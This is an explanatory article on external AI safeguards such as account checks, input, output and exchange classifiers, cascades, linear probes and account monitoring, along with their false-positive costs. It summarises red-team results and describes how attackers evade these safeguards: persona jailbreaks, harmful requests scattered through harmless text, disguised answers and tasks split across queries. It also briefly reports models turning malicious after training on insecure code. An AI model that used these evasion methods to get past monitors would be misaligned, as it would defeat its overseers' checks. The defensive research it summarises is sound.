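# Moving AI safety from the model to external classifiers and monitors

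## What does it mean to put safety outside the model?

External safeguards limit the misuse of an AI language model without changing the model. They include separate programs that check what people type and what the model answers, reviews of an account's activity over days or weeks, and rules on who may have an account. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rely on them most where misuse could do grave harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Developers can also put safety inside the model by training it to refuse harmful requests.

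Most large developers both train the model to behave safely and add safeguards outside it. Some researchers go further and assume that, whatever the training, whoever writes the input can always lead the model into behaviour its developer meant to exclude. A model that can be led this way is steerable. If every model is steerable, any safety has to come from outside the model.

### The model and the system around it

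A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. All the model's abilities are then stored in its weights, along with whatever it has learned about viruses or computer intrusion.

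Safety training comes later and changes the same weights. In the standard method, human raters score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for explosives, refusals become more likely. In adversarial training, developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. Both methods change how the model tends to use its knowledge but leave most of that knowledge in place. A developer can try to keep the knowledge out, for example by filtering the training data, but removing virology would leave the model of little use to virologists.

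A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for most or all harmful questions in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a mechanical procedure that turns any question into an input to which the model responds as it would with no restrictions. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for other questions instead of searching for a new jailbreak each time.

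People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Account records and filters that block harmful inputs are part of the system, and turning a filter on or off doesn't change the model's weights. So anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without these protections.

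### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a program that finds which machines on a network still have a known security flaw. A hospital's IT department needs such a program, but an intruder looking for a way in would also want one.

The earliest check is on the person opening an account, before the developer knows what they will ask. The developer can see a name, a payment method and perhaps a passport, and can check whether these match a user it has already banned. It can then turn the applicant away, or allow ordinary use and keep the riskier capabilities for people it has vetted. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection include entries on identity verification, age assurance and the Cyber Verification Program. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, would require something like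 a passport from anyone using a model with strong knowledge of biology. This would make it hard to hold a second account, and the police would know whom to look for.

But many requests arrive through another company's product, and the user's account is then with that company. In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic invites business customers to pass on a coded identifier for each of their users so that it can trace a violation to one person, but it leaves the choice to the customer. OpenAI recommends identity checks to businesses that build on its models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that developers apply outside training, these checks are optional and entirely the customer's job. The account check may therefore be strict or almost absent, depending on which company's product the request came through.

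The next component is the input classifier, a separate detector that judges the prompt alone, without seeing an answer. If the prompt looks bad enough, the system can refuse immediately and record the incident. For moderately suspicious prompts, Redwood Research suggests routing to a weaker model that could not give much dangerous help whatever the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler measure, in which the system adds instructions to the model's input to steer its reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

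If the prompt passes, it reaches the underlying model, the language model that all the other layers surround. This is usually the most capable component in the chain and the best equipped to work out what a request is for, but it is also the one that the attacker's words act on most directly. Safety training gives it one means of protection, declining all or part of a request. While the model runs, the developer can monitor it with a linear probe, a kind of classifier that takes very little compute. The probe reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces on the way to an answer.

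The answer then goes to an output classifier. Some designs judge the answer alone, while others, called exchange classifiers, judge it together with its prompt. The prompt matters because an answer such as "yes, the second one" is meaningless without the question. The system can still withhold the answer at this point, but once the user has read it, later layers can only prevent future harm.

The system also logs the prompt, the answer and any alarms. Logging doesn't block anything, but it makes usage monitoring possible, which means reviewing an account's activity across many requests. Our network-scanning request may look innocent on its own but suspicious after forty others about the same hospital. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that someone can split a harmful task into parts that each appear benign, and that reviewing accounts only works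 if the provider can link those parts to one stable identity. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find abuses that show up only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

Review makes heavier sanctions possible. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that responds to repeated suspicious requests with a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. If the user's record is bad enough, a human reads it and reports the user to the authorities. The same developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of both the model and the classifiers, with an update every 24 hours. In practice, bans happen on a large scale. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) counts 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and 421 pieces of content reported to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse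 material.

Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. This protection depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses. If the wording that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, the two together provide little more protection than one alone.

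### False alarms and misses

No classifier can distinguish a hospital's request from an intruder's with certainty. It produces a score, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. A false positive is a harmless request that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a harmful one that scores below it. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also obstructs more honest users, and raising it does the reverse.

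A service that receives ten million harmless requests a day and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag ten thousand of them daily, so developers are wary of aggressive settings. The problem is worst where harmless and harmful requests look alike. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied cyber misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* partly because harmful prompts closely resemble valuable defensive ones and somewhat resemble everyday programming. They set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, unrelated traffic. The choice of weights determines how many attacks the developer will miss to avoid wrongly flagging other users.

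One system can have several thresholds, because some responses take more expert time than others. Redwood Research imagines human auditors reading the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the system automatically refuses or reroutes the most suspicious 2%. But each refusal gives an attacker a hint about what the detector flags, which they can use to try a different approach.

False positives also affect whole accounts. About 36,000 of the users Anthropic banned in the second half of 2024 appealed, and Anthropic reversed about 1,500 bans in that period, roughly 4% of the number of appeals. The error rate across all bans is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal had done nothing wrong.

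### Who is trying to get through

How well external safeguards work depends on who is using the model. Casual users are curious, annoyed, or have strayed into a harmful topic by accident. They have no plan and give up after a refusal or two, so even modest filters work well against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but warns that some attacks still get past them.

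A novice with harmful intent is more worrying. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice works at it for more than two weeks. Uplift is the added chance or scale of harm that access to the model gives the novice. It must be weighed against the evasion cost, which is the time or money the novice must spend to get past the safeguards. If jailbreaking the model takes longer than its help would save, the novice would do just as well with other sources, such as a library.

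A determined adversary has the time, skill or money to keep trying and to adapt. Refusals and bans hinder this attacker but don't end the attempt. Clymer and colleagues largely leave such people aside, because their argument covers only harm caused by novices. A developer who adopts it has to show separately that experts gain little from the model.

The line between novice and determined adversary is less firm than it appears in these definitions, because a skilled attacker can post or sell a jailbreak that a novice could not have found. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice could conceivably pay. The red team in their scheme, the people the developer authorises to attack its safeguards in order to measure them, also searches social media and black markets as real users would.

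### Three views of where the load should rest

If a model reliably refused harmful requests, its developer would need few other safeguards. Kramár and colleagues mention the hope that safety could rest mainly on training a model to refuse, but set it aside because current training methods are not robust enough. The developers who still take this approach are mostly those who publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without external filters.

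Large developers that keep their model weights private mostly use both safety training and external safeguards. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added stronger protections to new models, including real-time monitoring, after tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three kept their safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats a safer model as the first line of defence and external safeguards as the second.

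A more radical view is that the developer should assume the model is steerable and make the external safeguards strong enough to rely on. The clearest statement of this view is the Redwood Research proposal, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. Its safeguards resemble those of the less radical view and even include training the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but the proposal describes that measure as not "very key". Because both views can include the same safeguards, a better way to tell them apart is to remove the model's refusals from the safety argument and check whether it still holds.

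Redwood Research thinks that weak monitors can stop a would-be bioterrorist, because the attacker needs a great deal of help. Suppose that a catastrophe requires 100 queries, and that the monitors catch only 5% of dangerous queries, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If a single detection is enough to end the attempt, the developer stops the attacker before the work is finished about 99.4% of the time.

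Every number in that calculation is open to dispute. With 200 such attackers, one would get through on average. Redwood Research answers that the developer should shut the service or tighten its monitoring once more than three police investigations are open. The assumption that an attacker needs 100 queries matters even more. If ten very good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the attacker only about 40% of the time. Redwood doubts that ten would be enough but admits that the disagreement might depend on this. The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, which is false if one jailbreak repeatedly deceives both the model and the monitors. Redwood hopes that if the developer bans attackers at the first detection, they will not get enough tries to find such a jailbreak.

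The proposal describes it as plausible, though very uncertain, that the first really dangerous models will be considerably harder to jailbreak by default than models were in the days of GPT-4. If so, a developer who assumes the model is steerable will build more protection than necessary.

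## Why expect a language model to stay steerable?

There are three main arguments for treating every model as steerable. The first is that a language model has no goals of its own and plays whatever character its input suggests. The second is that training makes bad behaviour rare, but some inputs can still elicit it. The third is that a model often lacks the information needed to tell that a request is harmful. These arguments are separate and rest on different evidence, and the third would hold even for a model that nobody could jailbreak.

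### A text predictor that plays characters

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. It outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The system generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simple way to turn this into a chatbot. Software alternates the user's text with the model's, after a hidden opening passage that introduces a helpful assistant and gives a few lines of sample dialogue. The likeliest continuation is then whatever such an assistant would write next.

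This procedure doesn't require the model to want anything. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares the model to a law of physics, which applies to both a rock and a person with plans but has no goals of its own. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, as competently as the model's abilities allow. The goals belong to the character, and if the scene changes, a character with opposite goals can take over.

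Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks with it. A chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if asked to generate the final reveal again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They think its character works the same way. The model never settles on one character but keeps open a range of them that fit the conversation so far, and each new line shifts that range. Since the user writes many of those lines, the user can lead the chatbot into a part its designers never intended. On this view, the model has no true nature for a jailbreak to expose.

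The older theory of AI risk, as janus recounts it, started from a system whose behaviour all flows from a goal, and asked what it might do to people in pursuit of that goal. A pure predictor gives less reason for that fear. Training gives it no incentive to control its own prompt, janus argues, because during training it never writes text that becomes part of its later input. People choose the prompt, and people have goals, so the main danger comes from the person using the model. Account checks, classifiers and bans are all aimed at that person.

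But neither work concludes that a model without goals is harmless. A model simulating a schemer can still plan and persuade. Shanahan and colleagues add that once a chatbot can send email or use the web, it matters much less whether the chatbot acts for itself or only plays a character who does. So the argument puts more emphasis on misuse but doesn't rule out harm from a model's own conduct.

### Does the picture survive later training?

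Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and *Simulators* is also about models trained only to predict text. Today's assistants have also had safety training, in which they learn from scores on answers they wrote themselves. This weakens janus's reason for expecting a model to have no incentive to control the prompt. Anyone applying the argument to a modern assistant also has to show that the basic description still holds after this later training.

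Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model mostly does stay steerable. They think a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. They explain that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the broader malice doesn't appear, since writing such code on request isn't a sign of bad character.

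This version of the theory is less favourable to steerability than the earlier ones. A refined character could have settled traits, and how easily a user can dislodge them is an empirical question. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant character fully explains the model's behaviour. The network might only run the character, much as an operating system runs a program, or it might have some agency of its own and play the Assistant for its own reasons. In the second case, controlling the input would not be enough to control the model's behaviour.

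One way to test this is to look at a model's preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that if a model's character is more than surface role-play, its values should be stable across situations and over time. Mazeika and colleagues reported something close to that in 2025, when they had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The models' preferences were consistent, more so in larger models, and held up under rewording and translation into seven languages.

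Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, suspected that rewording was too weak a test. They put similar choices inside ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models. The broad ranking of outcomes held across tasks, but the exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In a second experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as how democratic or how "cool" they were, and 37% of the 300 comparisons between two tasks showed a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least, so stability did not increase with capability here.

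There is also evidence on the other side. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions over 54 runs. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) surveys related work and finds that models have structured priorities, though these depend on how researchers elicit them.

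A trained model therefore seems to have real tendencies that context can shift a long way. This fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that it has no values of its own, and it is enough to worry a developer. Trhlik and colleagues shifted models' preferences without trying to attack the models. On the other hand, they measured preferences, and a model's preferences about countries could change while it still refused to help with a weapon.

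### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

A model that misbehaves in only one conversation out of a million after safety training is still vulnerable if some input makes the misbehaviour likely, because an attacker will look for that input. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an input always exists under certain assumptions.

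They begin by giving every sentence a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then treat the model's output as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives each text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the two components give it, and α is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the shares because some text is much more typical of one component than of the other. The number β measures how far apart the components are, or roughly how much one well-chosen sentence can shift the balance between them. The ill-behaved component must have an average score of γ or worse after any prompt, where γ is negative.

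The theorem states that for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε. The number of sentences this takes is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer adds little to the length of the prompt. With an α of about two in a billion, a β of 5 and an ε of 0.1, values in the range that Wolf and colleagues consider realistic, the formula gives a prompt of just under five sentences. If further training makes the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the length rises to just over six.

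Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. If the developer puts instructions to behave well at the start of the input, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and make good behaviour more likely, so the attacker again has to write more. The system can also generate many answers and return only the one with the best score. With the values above, the attacker needs about 1.4 more sentences if the system chooses the best of a thousand answers. Unlike this scheme, an output classifier can return no answer at all.

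The theorem's most important assumption is that the model is a mixture, with one component that stays bad for as long as the text continues and still has a fixed share of the output. This amounts to assuming that the model contains something like a persistent bad character, which the right input can bring out. The theorem therefore depends on the character view and can't serve as independent support for it. It doesn't apply to a model that writes a bad sentence one time in a thousand whatever came before, because that model has no persistent bad component and no prompt can make it worse. It also wouldn't apply if a developer could train a model to recover after every lapse, however long the conversation.

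The proof also assumes that nothing adjusts the model while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend research on methods that make such adjustments, for example by steering the model's internal activations.

They tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model with safety training, using attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so they used a specially trained copy as a stand-in for the ill-behaved one. The model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the raw one. From this they conjecture that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

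Expressing disagreeable opinions is very different from giving competent help with a weapon. The scores measure whether a behaviour appears in a sentence, and a model playing a villain may still give instructions that don't work. The formula also doesn't measure the effort needed for evasion, since a short prompt can still take months to find. Wolf and colleagues found their prompts by a practical method, but they had access to the model's weights. For an outsider facing a private model, the theorem gives a reason to expect that a successful prompt exists, but little indication of how hard it would be to find.

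### How firmly trained character holds

Tests that put trained models under pressure give better evidence. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report some of the most encouraging results in *Open Character Training*. They trained eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one, into three small open-weight models. They then asked the models 500 questions, adding various instructions to drop the role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given their character only through a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character.

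In a harder version, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued from it. A classifier recognised the trained character in the second reply with an accuracy score of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 after both training stages, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 after only the first. So the text already in a conversation does not alone determine the character that follows, contrary to the purest version of the role-play view.

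These were mild tests, though. All three models had fewer than 10 billion weights, while many current models have hundreds of billions. The added instructions were fixed in advance, whereas a determined adversary would adapt. The experiment also measured personality, not whether the models refused harmful requests. The malicious character was one of the eleven, so the method can anchor bad characters too.

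*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to real misuse on three larger open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Asked harmful questions directly, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With jailbreaks that assigned the model a different persona, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%, depending on the model. Training had made harmful answers rare in ordinary use but still easy to elicit, much as Wolf and colleagues would predict. However, the jailbreaks used the system prompt, which a business customer normally controls and an ordinary chat user does not.

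Lu and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activations while each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The activations varied mainly along one direction, which reflects how closely a role resembles the default Assistant. They call this direction the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness, although nobody was attacking them. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Models near the Assistant end very rarely answered harmful questions, but the further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer one.

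The researchers then tried to steady two of the models by pushing their activations back up whenever they fell below a set level on the axis. This cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Wolf and colleagues had hoped for this kind of control during use, but a 60% cut to success rates like those above would still leave about 26% to 35% of the attempts working. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character.

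Other research suggests something similar. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Adversarial training helps, but *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the gain in robustness as partial and notes that the training can make models less useful in general.

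This evidence supports treating current refusals as breakable. It doesn't establish that every future model will be steerable, and the weakest results come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. Better training might make jailbreaks much harder, and a hard enough jailbreak will stop a novice with little time or money.

### The phishing email

A model that couldn't be jailbroken would still lack the context to recognize some harmful requests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails in *AI safety is not a model property*. A typical one tells the recipient that a project has an urgent deadline and asks them to click on a link. The text reads like an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model that refused to write phishing emails would have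 to refuse to write legitimate emails too, including honest marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. A student can cheat because the model has no information about whether an essay question is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model that never broke a rule would still help with a good deal of misuse. They don't claim that models must stay steerable, since they regard jailbreaks as potentially fixable.

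Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same category. Intimate images of adults are a harder case, because the model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. Many developers have their models refuse all such images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile, since a ban on nudes burdens honest users far less than a ban on emails would.

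That concession implies that refusal also makes sense for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed help with producing a nerve agent, since honest users lose little by it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) makes a similar argument in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay. He accepts many of its points but thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement, and blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to it than their title suggests, since they say that training models to refuse is not useless.

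Some of their examples are also out of date. In 2024 they argued that information about pathogens was already easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By late 2025, tests at three large developers could not rule out that models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. And a model that carries out a whole phishing campaign, including the page behind the link, has access to the malicious part, though a careful attacker can still hide that part from the model by creating the page elsewhere.

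The same argument applies if the decision moves from the model to a separate classifier. An input classifier reads the request for a work email and an output classifier reads the finished email, but like the model, neither has access to the web page or the sender's intentions. If the developer sets the classifier's threshold low enough to catch phishing, it will also block marketing emails.

It helps if a safeguard can examine more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to identify malicious use afterwards, from an account's records, than to build safety into the model. An account may hold hundreds of requests, and an analyst can take time to review them. The analyst may also have evidence from the attack itself, such as a social media disinformation campaign that contains text the model wrote. But by then some of the harm has already happened.

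Narayanan and Kapoor also want more defences where attacks arrive. An email scanner or a list of known malicious web addresses can check a link that the model never processed, and both work just as well on emails that people write. However, these defences put the burden on everyone except the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the cost to society is large and that no legal tool makes developers pay their share.

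So the phishing example supports reviewing accounts and protecting inboxes, but gives little reason to filter text. The case for filters has to rest on the weakness of trained character. If an attacker's words can move a model out of its usual role, it may help to have a separate program that takes no part in the conversation and only checks whether the text is dangerous. This works best when the danger is visible in the text itself, as in a request for a weapon recipe.

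## How do classifiers around a model work, and what do they cost?

Before a separate program can check text for danger, its developer has to define what counts as dangerous and supply many examples. Real examples are scarce because few people ask an assistant for help with a chemical weapon, and a new kind of attack has no examples until somebody uses it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic has language models write the examples instead.

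### From written rules to trained classifiers

Anthropic starts with a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. It lists forbidden content, such as how to acquire, purify or scale up production of restricted chemicals, and permitted content on nearby subjects, such as the properties of household chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential because it keeps the classifiers from blocking too much harmless chemistry.

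A language model then writes questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic uses a model that it has not trained to refuse, since an ordinary one would decline much of the work. Software produces more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text, which it buys from contractors instead of taking it from customers' conversations. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

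These examples train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier classifies the whole prompt. As the model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off as soon as that estimate passes a threshold. Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more evidence, but the user would see nothing until then.

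The output classifier can catch a dangerous answer however the attacker obtained it, but it evaluates the answer without the prompt. An attacker might therefore try to get an answer that makes no sense on its own. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to produce such answers, so each classifier catches some of what the other misses.

### The 2025 results

The best-known figures from 2025 come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic built to be as robust as possible. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using classifiers made from the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242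 to 7,417. The usual summary of "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure based on the low end of that interval.

The attackers had ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no attacker's combined reports answered more than six.

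The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any company to offer as a product. A filter that blocked everything would have done even better in this test, so the result proves only that classifiers can be robust when refusals of honest users don't count against them.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a multi-step project to illustrate what the result could mean for risk. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of the questions, as their most successful red-teamer did, and partial information on the rest. For a project of ten steps, the chance of a detailed answer at every step would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. They treat the steps as independent and equally hard, but the questions in the test varied widely in difficulty, from four successful reports on the hardest to more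 than thirty on the easiest.

The test also exposed a fault in the software around the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the output.

To find out what each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against several configurations. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model not trained to refuse and about 14% against the normal safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The success rate without classifiers was probably low because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers.

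Anthropic designed the second system to be practical to run. It built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted content and covered only chemical weapons. It then tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

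These figures are good, but they describe a narrow task. The rise in refusals was more noticeable among chemistry questions. When Anthropic applied the same improved methods to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 4.4% also comes from a fixed list of attacks, while a person can change a failed attack and try again.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public demonstration in which people tried to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

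Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a crowd competing for modest prizes still found a universal jailbreak in under a week.

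### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Further testing found a structural weakness in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited the division between the classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others disguised the answer, sometimes so well that it could be understood only alongside its prompt.

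The disguises attackers use to get past classifiers also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. So an attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive much worse help. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

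Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then judges each new batch of answer tokens together with everything before it. This needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well for the task.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours.

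The two designs guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because their earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The drawback of the newer design was that its safeguards needed about 50% more compute, because a larger model replaced the small output classifier and had to process every answer.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

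Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one only uses some extra compute and the user never notices it. The developer can therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks, even though it isn't very accurate.

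In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the second-stage classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the first stage costs 0.33 units per exchange and the second stage averages 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so any further saving had to come mainly from there.

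Overall, the cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier gave a threefold saving by itself, so only part of the reduction came from the two-stage design. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and took an average of 33 hours to find each one.

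### How a linear probe works

Anthropic's next step was to replace the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from all the layers, W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant added to the weighted sum. The total, z_t, is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, a logit of 3 means about 95%, and a logit of −3 means about 5%. Training adjusts only W and b, so the guarded model doesn't change.

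A single odd token can produce a high score by accident. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on the average of the last M logits, with M set to 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The average is high only if the evidence is fairly consistent over about a sentence of text. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

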